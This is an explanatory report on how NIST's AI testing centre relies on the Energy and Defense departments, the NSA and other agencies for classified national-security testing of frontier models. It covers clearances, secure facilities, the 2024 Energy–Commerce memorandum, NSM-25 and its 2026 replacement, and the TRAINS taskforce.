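# How NIST relies on other US agencies to test AI models for national-security risks

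## What testing for weapons risks requires and what NIST has

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. It is part of the Department of Commerce and does not regulate anyone. Most of its staff work on subjects such as physical measurement, materials and fire safety. Since 2023 it has also housed a small centre that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One purpose of the tests is to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or break into important computer systems.

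Testing AI models for national-security risks partly requires classified information, and most of the people, buildings and networks that handle it belong to other agencies. These are mainly the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Starting in 2024, NIST's centre made agreements to draw on these agencies' resources. In 2026 the NSA took over the lead on classified testing of cyber abilities.

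### Why some tests are secret

Most tests of AI models are open. A university can ask a model biology questions, grade the answers against a published key and publish the score. Open testing is harder when the questions concern real weapons. People who try to build a weapon from published literature get stuck at particular steps, and governments have spent decades learning which ones. Testing whether a model can help people past those steps requires asking about them, so a good list of questions also shows where the difficulties lie. Cyber tests can reveal sensitive information too if they use an unpatched flaw in real software or copy the layout of a network that the government wants to protect.

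Marking the answers requires specialist knowledge, because a model can confidently describe a chemical process while making an error most chemists would miss. Only someone who knows how the real process works can tell whether the description would help someone make a weapon. If that expert writes down the correct answer as a marking key, the key may itself be secret, and so may the results. A transcript in which the model answers correctly is working weapons advice confirmed by an expert, and a hostile government could learn from even a bare score which model is worth stealing.

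Testers can avoid some of this by using stand-in questions, for instance about a harmless microbe that takes similar laboratory skills to a dangerous one. Stand-in tests are inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them. But somebody has to check that success on the stand-in predicts success on the real task, and that check requires the secret information.

### Clearances, need to know and secure rooms

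A *security clearance* is an official finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Much intelligence is also designated "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI), which has further access restrictions. Job advertisements shorten Top Secret clearance with SCI access to TS/SCI. Under the rule of *need to know*, cleared people see only the information their task requires, even at their level of clearance, and whoever holds the information decides whether they need it.

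Nuclear weapons information has its own classification rules. Congress created the category *Restricted Data* in 1946 and kept it, with a new definition, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the special nuclear material inside them. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, without the decision by an official that other information requires. The government has long held that this applies even to information a private person works out independently, and it presumably also applies to information a model works out. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for access to Restricted Data, the higher of which is the Q clearance. A Commerce Department employee with a TS/SCI clearance would not normally get access on that basis alone.

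A *secure facility* is a room or building that the government has approved for classified work, with controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and computers cut off from the public internet. Frontier models usually run on their developers' servers, so a tester who types a secret question into one sends that secret to the developer. To avoid this, the model must be installed on an approved network with enough hardware to run it, or the developer must have an approved network of its own.

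Testing whether a model can find the mistake in a faulty nuclear weapon design requires security clearance, a secure room, the model, a weapons expert and somebody who knows how to get a model to perform at its best, all in one place. A NIST employee with the right clearance but an ordinary office cannot open the file that holds the design. The employee could run the test in a secure room with the model running inside it, but would need a weapons physicist to judge which answers are right. A physicist at a national laboratory cannot do this if the laboratory has no copy of the model on its secure network, because there are no answers to judge. NIST's centre was set up to supply the skill of getting a model to perform at its best.

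### The measurement agency and its testing centre

In a paper for a budget hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) described NIST's mission as promoting US innovation and industrial competitiveness. AI is a small part of NIST's work. For 2026, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 1,188 posts and $332 million for the core measurement programme, compared with 93 posts and $56 million for AI. The testing centre accounts for only part of the AI figures.

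The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). A presidential memorandum of October 2024 shaped its national-security role, making it the main contact for companies on testing and directing it to work with the NSA on classified tests of cyber abilities. A senior official called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter", according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mandate further towards national security and foreign AI. By the end of September 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI.

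The clearest evidence on whether NIST does classified testing itself is the remit on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The centre's task is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, and to coordinate with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. This limits the centre's job but does not establish what its staff could do if asked. Still, a body with no duty to lead classified tests has less reason to build the means for them and a weaker case for funding.

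### Experts and clearances

NIST has its own specialists in chemistry, biology and cyber. *Careers at CAISSI*, a NIST page last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams at the centre, including a Chem/Bio team and a Cyber team. The Chem/Bio team evaluates models that predict or design biological molecules, builds benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and runs tests meant to show effects on national security. The Cyber team tests how well models find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. It is harder to say how deep this expertise goes, because a molecular biologist who can test a protein-design model may not know how a state weapons programme turned a pathogen into a weapon.

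None of the six teams covers nuclear or radiological threats. The mandate gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks, and NIST's 2027 request justified the centre's expansion by citing cyber, chemical and biological threats, but not nuclear ones. NIST does employ nuclear scientists at its Center for Neutron Research, which has 194 posts, but they use neutrons to study materials, which is very different from weapon design. Together, this is strong evidence that NIST has no in-house team to test for nuclear-weapons risks.

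Job notices are the best evidence about clearances at NIST. In an undated notice from the CAISI period, NIST sought a senior specialist in offensive cyber work. The job would "require immediate access to classified intelligence", and applicants had to hold a TS/SCI clearance already. A second notice, which a job board carried on 1 May 2026 under the title NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, set the same condition. The centre evidently wanted people on both its cyber and chemical-biological teams who could work with secret material from their first day.

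The centre also wanted to hire quickly, so it required applicants to hold a current clearance. For a research-security job elsewhere in the agency, NIST asked only that the applicant be able to obtain and keep a TS/SCI clearance, which is easier to meet because the employer can sponsor the investigation after making an offer. The centre's requirement avoided that wait but limited the field mostly to people who had already worked for the military, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors. Few of them are also experts in testing language models. NIST advertised both of the centre's posts under a hiring authority for occupations in which it has a "severe shortage of candidates".

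Other work on the same subject seems not to need classified information. For a "national security-related" post testing biological AI models, NIST's listed conditions included registration for military service, a drug test and a financial disclosure, but not a security clearance. Earlier, in the AISI period, NIST's *Biologist Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* sought somebody to lead the institute's biosecurity team. Classified files cannot be handled at home, so most of that job was probably unclassified. If so, the centre moved towards classified work between that notice and the May 2026 notice.

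The job advertisements show that NIST wanted cleared staff, but they are weak evidence that it hired any. By 30 September 2026 none of the six teams was hiring, which could mean that NIST had filled the posts or that it had given up on them. NIST has not published how many of the centre's staff hold clearances, but the shortage and the centre's size suggest that few do. The two notices list only intelligence clearances, not the Energy Department's Q clearance, which is consistent with the centre having no nuclear team.

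### Rooms and networks

There is little public information about whether the centre has access to secure rooms. Its careers page mentions no secure room or classified network at its offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, but this is weak evidence because agencies do not usually advertise such rooms to job-seekers. The two TS/SCI notices suggest that staff do have access to a secure room, since a person who needs classified intelligence from the first day needs somewhere to read it. The room could belong to NIST, another part of the Commerce Department or a partner agency.

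In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and according to AI Law Wiki (2026) these allow testing in classified environments. The wiki does not identify the owner of those environments, and a wiki is a weak source for the terms of a contract. It is clearer that the 2027 budget request was not a plan to build a secure facility. Of the $16 million that NIST sought for the centre's expansion, it put nothing under land and structures and $1.8 million under equipment, which might or might not include computers for a classified network. The 34 new posts include research scientists, evaluation scientists, IT specialists and two senior cyber offense specialists, but no security officer to run a classified room.

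The 2027 request would cut NIST's account for building safety, maintenance and major repairs from $128 million in 2026 to $87.8 million. That could leave less money for a new secure suite, but this too is an inference, and a loose one, because a single room costs little compared with the upkeep of a campus.

### Money and headcount

The evidence on money is much firmer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that government struggles to recruit testers whom private companies pay far better (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. That was the most it could receive, because Congress allotted it "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for NIST's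 AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Other figures for the centre's funding are higher because they count different things. In its 2027 request, NIST gives the centre's existing base as $11 million and asks for $27 million in total. IFP, a Washington think tank, arrived at about $15 million for 2026 by adding a share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimates the full cost of one technical employee at roughly $350,000 a year. At that rate, a $10 million appropriation would pay for fewer than thirty people across the centre's six teams, with nothing left for computing or contracts.

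On 19 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, protested in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) against reported plans to dismiss about 500 NIST staff who were still on probation. The group acknowledged that the reports were unconfirmed. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said in 2026 that the agency had shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office, partly through resignations. His own laboratory had lost about 89 people and was down to 289.

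The testing centre reports directly to NIST's director, so the laboratory's losses are not the centre's. Authorised posts in NIST's AI programme rose from 81 in 2025 to 93 in 2026, while posts across its main research account fell from 2,675 to 2,450. The 2025 cuts therefore left the rest of NIST with fewer people to lend the centre, but they are not evidence that the centre itself shrank. The 2027 request would also cut funding for NIST's biotechnology programme, the obvious place to look for in-house biologists, by 35 percent to $38 million, though it would not remove posts.

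The centre's own staff losses are better documented among its leaders. It hired a director in April 2026 who left within days, and the successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to act as director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, a significant loss for an organisation of perhaps a few dozen people.

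Outsiders also found it harder to see what the centre could do. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the White House had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test findings, and asked it to allow the research to be released where possible. The centre has not stopped publishing altogether, although the Associated Press was reporting by November that it had. NIST has since posted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and has put out draft guidance for comment until February 2027. Some of the centre's outside help comes from industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks in October through its partnership with the centre.

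More money would narrow some of these gaps but probably not the one in weapons expertise. IFP estimated that the centre needed $26 million a year for a minimal version of its duties and $84 million for all of them. IFP's published summary budgets for staff, overheads, contracts and computing but has no separate line for secure rooms or networks. IFP expected the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats with agencies that already had the experts, such as the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. NIST's plans for paying such partners look modest. Of the $16 million increase it requested, $579,000 falls under goods and services from other federal bodies.

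## Which agency tests what under the 2024 agreements

NIST's agreement to borrow experts and secure facilities from the Department of Energy is a memorandum of understanding between the Departments of Energy and Commerce. It involves no payment and only records what the two departments intended to do for each other. Officials signed it in July and August 2024 and announced it on 30 October. On 24 October, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), an order that divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies and set deadlines. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, but the Energy–Commerce memorandum probably still stands.

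### The Energy–Commerce memorandum

The Department of Energy can lend NIST computing power and nuclear expertise. Its 17 national laboratories operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2024, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* divides the testing of AI models between Energy and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, by type of risk and by secrecy.

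Commerce, acting through NIST, leads unclassified evaluations of how models affect national security, public safety, the economy and society. The threats listed for these evaluations are chemical, biological and cyber threats, autonomy (a model acting without human direction) and loss of control (people becoming unable to correct or stop a model). The list is open-ended, but nuclear threats are not on it. Energy leads both classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear threats and for radiological ones, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Energy also "performs" both kinds of evaluation for chemical and biological threats, before and after a model's release.

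Commerce leads the unclassified chemical and biological tests, but neither department leads the classified ones. Classified cyber testing does not appear in the text, presumably because most of the expertise for it is at the NSA, which is not a party to the agreement.

Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. This is a large part of what NIST contributes, since Energy has the weapons physicists but needs models for them to test. Energy depends less on NIST than NIST does on Energy, because a general clause lets both departments work with any other public or private organisation. Energy can therefore make its own arrangements with a company without NIST.

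In return, Energy may "read-in" Commerce staff on "classified outcomes and conclusions", which means giving them access to that information. Energy does this only "as necessary and appropriate", and the staff must hold the right clearance and have a need to know. Because the clause covers only outcomes and conclusions, a Commerce official could learn that a model had failed a nuclear test without seeing the questions, the model's answers or the expert's marking. NIST is a measurement agency, and its staff can hardly judge whether a result is sound if they do not know how the testers got it. Both departments also say they intend to share red-teaming techniques (ways of deliberately pushing a model into doing harm), but only "as appropriate".

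The terms for computers and laboratory staff also leave control with Energy. The department intends to tell Commerce which computers are available for testing, including classified cloud systems for staff with the right clearance. It promises its "best effort within existing processes" when Commerce asks to use them, which probably means that NIST gets no priority over other users. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, and their staff take part in joint work at the direction of Energy or the NNSA. Commerce agreed to work with Energy's program offices when dealing with the laboratories, so NIST would not normally commission tests directly from a laboratory's weapons physicists.

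The U.S. Department of Energy's public announcement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), said the laboratories could now "lend" technical capacity and expertise to NIST and AISI. It named classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks as a key focus, although the agreement names no leader for that work. It did not mention nuclear tests.

### No legal duties, money or staff

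The memorandum creates no "legally binding obligations between the Parties", and its lists of tasks begin with the word "intend", so Commerce could not use it to force Energy to test a model. Making it binding would probably add little, because two departments of the same government normally settle disputes at the White House rather than in court.

The agreement makes all joint work depend on available funds and staff. It does not provide for any "exchange of funds, reimbursement, or manpower", and each department bears its own costs. If a physicist at a national laboratory spends a month testing a model for NIST, the Department of Energy has to cover that month from its own budget, which leaves less for the work that Congress funded it to do. The departments would need a separate agreement to pay a laboratory for tests or to post one of its scientists to NIST.

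Federal agencies often write memoranda of understanding in this way because it lets officials agree on roles without waiting for a budget. The memorandum is therefore evidence of a plan, not of any test. Outsiders can check few of its promises, but one is the departments' intention to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing. NIST's director signed on 22 August 2024, so the announcement was due by 21 September. It came 39 days late.

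The agreement took effect once both departments had signed and expires after five years, in August 2029, unless they renew it. Either department can leave earlier by giving 30 days' notice. Energy named Helena Fu, who directed its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, as its coordinator, and Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director. The coordinators were to meet at least once a year and communicate regularly about red-teaming and national security.

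### National Security Memorandum 25

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) kept the same basic division and brought in more agencies. Section 3.3 made AISI the main contact for companies and directed it to build a lasting ability to lead unclassified tests of models before their release. It expressly excluded nuclear risk from AISI's work and assigned it to the Department of Energy. It also directed other agencies to build a lasting ability to run classified tests in their own fields.

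The deadlines ran from 24 October 2024. The table gives the ones that concern testing, with the dates worked out.

| Agency | Risk | Classified? | Task and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, coordinating with AISI | Offensive cyber operations | Yes | Develop the ability to test models quickly: 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
| Energy, mainly through the NNSA, with AISI and NSA | Nuclear and radiological | Both | Seek to develop the ability to test: 21 February 2025 (120 days). First evaluations: 22 April 2025 (180 days). Report to the president: 21 July 2025 (270 days), then yearly |
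| AISI | Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomous malicious behaviour | No | Pursue tests of at least two models before release: 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI, consulting Defense | Chemical and biological | Yes | Roadmap for future tests: 22 May 2025 (210 days) |
| Energy | Chemical and biological | Yes | Pilot project supplying experts and facilities: 21 July 2025 (270 days) |
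| Homeland Security | Chemical and biological | Yes | Threat information, and help in judging proposed tests and their results: ongoing |
| AISI | All assessments it made or received | Not specified | Report to the president: 21 July 2025 (270 days), then yearly |

Biden's officials wrote the timetable, but every dated task in the table fell due after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The earliest deadlines came 32 days later.

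Biden also asked more of some agencies than others. He told the NSA to develop a testing capability, but told Energy only to "seek to develop" one. AISI had only to "pursue" its tests, "subject to private sector cooperation", so it could have met its deadline by asking two companies, even if both refused. Energy had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA receiving a model at the right level of classification, so it had no deadline for it if no company handed over a model.

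NSM-25 put no agency in overall charge of classified chemical and biological tests. It directed that the US government "shall advance" them and had three agencies write the roadmap together. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes a somewhat larger role, including coordinating across the government on assessments of "chemical, biological, and other threats". NSM-25 gave the department a share in that coordination, alongside AISI and Homeland Security.

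Any agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with AISI, a small unclassified testing centre, within 30 days of finishing the tests, as far as the protection of classified information allowed. If AISI or another agency found that a model's capabilities could be used to harm public safety significantly, AISI was the government's main channel for telling the developer.

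Biden required any agency that wanted to use an AI system for national-security purposes to do its own evaluation of the system, instead of having AISI test it.

### One imaginary model

The example below is invented, and the points where it stalls are inferred from the wording of the two texts.

If AISI asks a company for early access to a model for itself and the Department of Energy, the company can refuse, because testing is voluntary. No test then takes place unless Energy has its own agreement with the company. The company could also accept AISI's tests, which can run on the company's servers, but refuse Energy's, which would probably require putting a copy of the model on a government network. Biden's officials evidently foresaw this difficulty, since they told Energy to prepare the technical and legal means of moving private companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely.

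Government action can also cut off testers' access to a model, as a 2026 case suggests. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with AI company Anthropic's technology. The NNSA had teamed up with the company only the previous August. Such an order could stop a test even when both the developer and the testers wanted it.

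Suppose instead that everyone agrees, and the model reaches the NNSA's secure network on 20 March. AISI runs its unclassified chemical, biological and cyber tests and finds nothing alarming. The NNSA takes its full 30 days and finishes on 19 April. Its experts find that the model can correct a serious mistake in a nuclear weapon design, and the details are Restricted Data. The NNSA has another 30 days, until 19 May, to share the result with AISI, and by that date the model will have been on sale for 18 days.

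The NNSA could phone AISI about a finding like this the same afternoon, and probably would, but it would have to find someone there who is allowed to hear the details. NIST's job notices did not mention the Department of Energy's Q clearance. If nobody at AISI holds one, the NNSA must either wait for an official to get it or write a version with the secrets removed.

The second course is quicker, but AISI would be delivering a warning that its own staff do not fully understand. It might tell the company that the government has a nuclear concern about the model and recommends stronger safeguards. The company's engineers would want to know which questions produced the dangerous answers, so that they could block them and check that the block worked, but the AISI official could not tell them. If the company employed people with the right clearance, the NNSA could brief them directly, because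 AISI was the "primary" contact and not the only one. A large developer might have a few such people, but a small one probably has none.

After a warning, the company decides whether to release the model. Neither NSM-25 nor the Energy–Commerce memorandum gave the agencies power to delay a release or set a test result at which a developer should wait. Energy's yearly report to the president was to recommend any corrective action needed, including steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data, but a yearly report is too slow for a release planned within days.

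AISI might find little biological risk in an unclassified test that used a harmless stand-in microbe, while Energy's classified test of the same model found a serious risk. Under NSM-25, either agency's judgement was enough to send a warning. But there was no rule for settling the disagreement, and AISI staff without access to Energy's test could not work out why the results differed. AISI might send the company a reassuring report and a warning in the same week.

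### Which deadlines the agencies met

Most of what Biden ordered was not meant to be public. The roadmap for chemical and biological tests was to go to the president's national security adviser, and the reports from AISI and the Department of Energy were to go to the president. The NSA's and NNSA's testing abilities consist of staff, computers and procedures, many of them secret. The agencies could have met all these deadlines without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement would not mean that an agency had missed one.

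NSM-25 gave AISI 180 days to pursue tests of two models before their release, and this is the deadline with the best public evidence. AISI and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Anthropic had released its model two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so strictly only the OpenAI test falls within the 180 days. But the order was only to "pursue" testing, so it would be hard to argue that AISI failed to comply.

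Biden also told AISI to issue guidance by 22 April 2025 on how developers should test for dangerous capabilities and manage the risks. In January 2025 AISI published a second draft of guidance on the misuse of AI models, which covered chemical, biological and cyber risks, but a draft for public comment is arguably less than the order required.

The agencies also had reason to doubt that NSM-25 would last. In January 2025, Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind it on his first day. Trump left it in place but revoked the 2023 executive order under which Biden had issued it. The think tank CFR concluded that NSM-25 would therefore need re-evaluation under Trump's new order on AI. Officials facing the 21 February deadlines were working under a memorandum that the new administration might soon withdraw. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for more than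 16 months of Trump's term.

### The replacement of June 2026

Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The stated reasons had little to do with safety testing. In the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the administration called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. Neither the new memorandum nor the fact sheet describes what the agencies had completed under NSM-25.

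When NSM-25 ended, so did the presidential orders that had tied the agencies' testing to NIST. Agencies were no longer under presidential order to send their results within 30 days to the centre, by then renamed CAISI. The requirement for yearly reports to the president on testing also ended, as did CAISI's role under NSM-25 as the channel for warnings. However, the Commerce Department had separately named the centre as industry's main government contact for testing when it renamed AISI in June 2025.

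The public text of NSPM-11 is about AI that the military and the intelligence agencies use themselves. It does not assign anyone to test commercial models for misuse by outsiders, such as a terrorist seeking help with a pathogen. Biden had addressed his memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce, among many others, but Trump did not, and the text of NSPM-11 does not mention Commerce, NIST or CAISI.

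Several provisions concern testing, but for purposes other than assessing misuse. National-security agencies must test the systems they adopt for reliability and security. A plan for computing facilities, due within 90 days, should include a test range for "national security use cases". The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. These methods may be useful for misuse testing, but the text does not require this use.

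Under the closest provision, the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA were to develop partnerships with willing AI companies by the same date. The partnerships' stated purpose is to protect American AI from attackers, including those who train a copy on a model's answers. They may include "joint AI red-team exercises", but such an exercise could test whether a spy can steal a model without testing whether the model can help design a weapon. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain duties missing from the public text.

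Two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations interpret Trump's policy differently in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through NIST and that Trump brought it "in-house". Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, sees "more continuity than change" in policy for the national-security agencies.

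Horowitz's description fits the testing better. Biden had already made agencies responsible for evaluating the AI they wanted to use, and Trump kept that work with them. Nguyen contrasts NIST's tests for public dangers with the government's tests of its own tools, but these are different jobs. Trump's memorandum dropped the tests for public dangers and did not assign them to anyone else.

Trump's separate executive order of 2 June, three days earlier, had partly filled the gap for cyber risks. It gave the NSA a role over frontier models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable for nuclear, chemical or biological risks, at least in its public text.

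### What survives of the Energy–Commerce memorandum

The rescission of NSM-25 does not by itself end the agreement between Energy and Commerce. The two departments signed the agreement two months before Biden issued that memorandum, and based it on the statutes that set out their powers, mainly the Department of Energy Organization Act and the laws governing NIST. The agreement cites Biden's 2023 executive order on AI only as background. It runs until August 2029 unless one of the departments has withdrawn. A withdrawal could easily go unnoticed, since it takes only 30 days' notice and the agreement does not require a public announcement.

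There is less evidence on whether anyone still uses the 2024 agreement. Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, describes it partly in the present tense, saying it "allows" the laboratories to lend their expertise, but does not report any current work. Commerce was still negotiating with companies shortly before the rescission. CAISI's three testing agreements date from May 2026, although CIO Dive reports that NIST later took down its announcement of them.

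On 4 August 2026, NIST announced a memorandum of understanding with Energy's Office of Science, which does not replace the 2024 agreement. It covers work on the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The announcement does not mention testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It lists biotechnology, quantum science and materials design as areas for joint work, and describes two NIST projects with the nonprofit MITRE, one to speed up drone production and one to build AI agents that detect and repair cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids.

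The agreement is also a poor substitute because the Office of Science signed it for the Energy Department. That office funds research, while the staff and facilities for testing AI models for nuclear-weapons risks belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose head was among the named signatories in 2024. NIST says it is discussing further areas of collaboration, so testing could still be added later.

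Without NSM-25, Energy's promise to share secret results with NIST's centre rests on the 2024 read-in clause, which is not binding. Meanwhile, the White House has taken a larger role in coordination between the departments. According to Reuters, in about April 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. In October, a White House official cited "coordination problems" with Commerce as a reason to bring the centre's leadership closer to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House official can press Energy to share a finding in a way that a small centre in Commerce cannot, but that influence depends on who holds the job and whether they choose to use it.

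## The TRAINS taskforce

Four weeks after Biden divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, in which those agencies would work together. The announcement came on 20 November 2024, as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

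AISI took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other first members:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI
- the Department of Energy, along with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA
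- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia design and engineer US nuclear weapons. The list does not name the NNSA, which oversees those three.

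The taskforce was to cover nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and NIST left room for other subjects. AISI chaired the taskforce, although Biden had excluded nuclear risk from AISI's own testing. This arrangement can work if the Department of Energy does the nuclear tests and AISI only runs the meetings. NSM-25's testing timetable did not include conventional military capabilities, and NIST did not explain what testing them would involve.

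NIST said the members would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national-security risks jointly and hold red-teaming exercises. It did not say when they would do this, how many tests they would run or whether the public would see any results, so it would be hard to show that the taskforce had broken a promise.

### What each member could lend

Each member was to lend its expertise, "technical infrastructure, and resources", but NIST did not specify what each would lend, so the table is inferred from the agencies' ordinary work.

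| Member | What it could lend |
|---|---|
| Defense's Chief Digital and AI Office | People who test AI for the armed forces and know which abilities would matter in a war |
| NSA | Specialists in breaking into networks, secret information about foreign hackers, classified computers |
| Energy and its ten laboratories | Weapons physicists, chemists, biologists, supercomputers, secure facilities |
| Homeland Security and CISA | Information about chemical and biological threats, knowledge of weak points in power grids and water systems |
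| NIH | Biologists who know which laboratory steps defeat beginners |

A group like TRAINS can combine knowledge that no single member has. Suppose AISI wants to know whether a model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. A virologist from NIH, which had no task in NSM-25's testing timetable, could point to the steps at which students usually fail. An analyst from Homeland Security might know whether any terrorist group had got that far. A biologist at Livermore could check whether success with a harmless microbe predicts success with the dangerous virus. AISI could ask each of them separately, but it would have to know whom to ask, and the experts would not hear each other's objections.

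Secrecy limits what taskforce members can discuss together, because everyone in a meeting must be cleared to hear what is said. Many NIH scientists probably have no clearance, and an NSA officer cleared for intelligence may have no access to nuclear-weapons secrets. Meetings of the whole taskforce are therefore probably unclassified or limited to fairly general secrets, with smaller groups doing the detailed work.

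### No budget, staff or authority on record

The chair of an interagency taskforce can call meetings, set the agenda and ask for help, but it cannot order members to do anything unless the president or Congress has given it that power. If AISI asked the NSA for two hackers for a month and the NSA refused, AISI could only ask the Commerce Secretary to raise the matter with the Defense Secretary or the White House. The chair's own position is also insecure because Congress has not written the centre into law, although FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors a bill that would.

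Federal law also makes the taskforce hard to fund. Agencies can spend only the money Congress gives them, and only for the purposes Congress specifies. For many years Congress has also generally barred agencies from pooling funds for an interagency committee without specific approval in law. A taskforce with no budget line therefore depends on what each member can spare from its own budget.

NIST mentioned no charter, budget or staff for the taskforce in its announcement or in its May 2026 statements. When IFP, a think tank, estimated the cost of the centre's duties in 2026, it included no separate item for running the taskforce. IFP suggested that partner agencies could lend the centre employees and keep paying their salaries, but only as one of several "piecemeal" stopgaps. That suggestion would be odd if TRAINS had already brought the centre a steady supply of borrowed staff, though some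 employees may already be on loan.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 is an example of stronger authority. According to Budd, it directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers. The order thus gave two of the taskforce's first members a joint testing duty. Budd's summary of the order mentions no role for CAISI.

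In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described the centre's informal reporting line to the White House, which may since have given the chair some influence with other agencies.

### The taskforce under Trump

Biden left office 61 days after the announcement. The new administration renamed AISI as CAISI and changed its mandate but kept the taskforce. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, working with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

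The plan also recommends that CAISI and the national-security agencies:

- build national-security tests together with research institutions and keep them up to date
- examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and other malicious behaviour
- recruit leading AI researchers, a recommendation that also covers Energy and the intelligence agencies

Another provision has CAISI convene federal agencies and outside researchers at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations. These are probably not TRAINS meetings, since most outside researchers would lack security clearances. None of the provisions mentions TRAINS by name.

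The plan gave CAISI a wider formal role than Biden had given AISI, because it has CAISI leading the evaluations and does not exclude nuclear risk, but it probably changed little in practice. NSM-25, which assigned nuclear testing to Energy, stayed in force for almost another year. The plan's provisions are "recommended policy actions" with no funding and, for shared testing, no deadlines. IFP describes the plan as a "should" and not a "shall". In a paper for a January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking how the White House science office was coordinating with agencies to carry out the plan.

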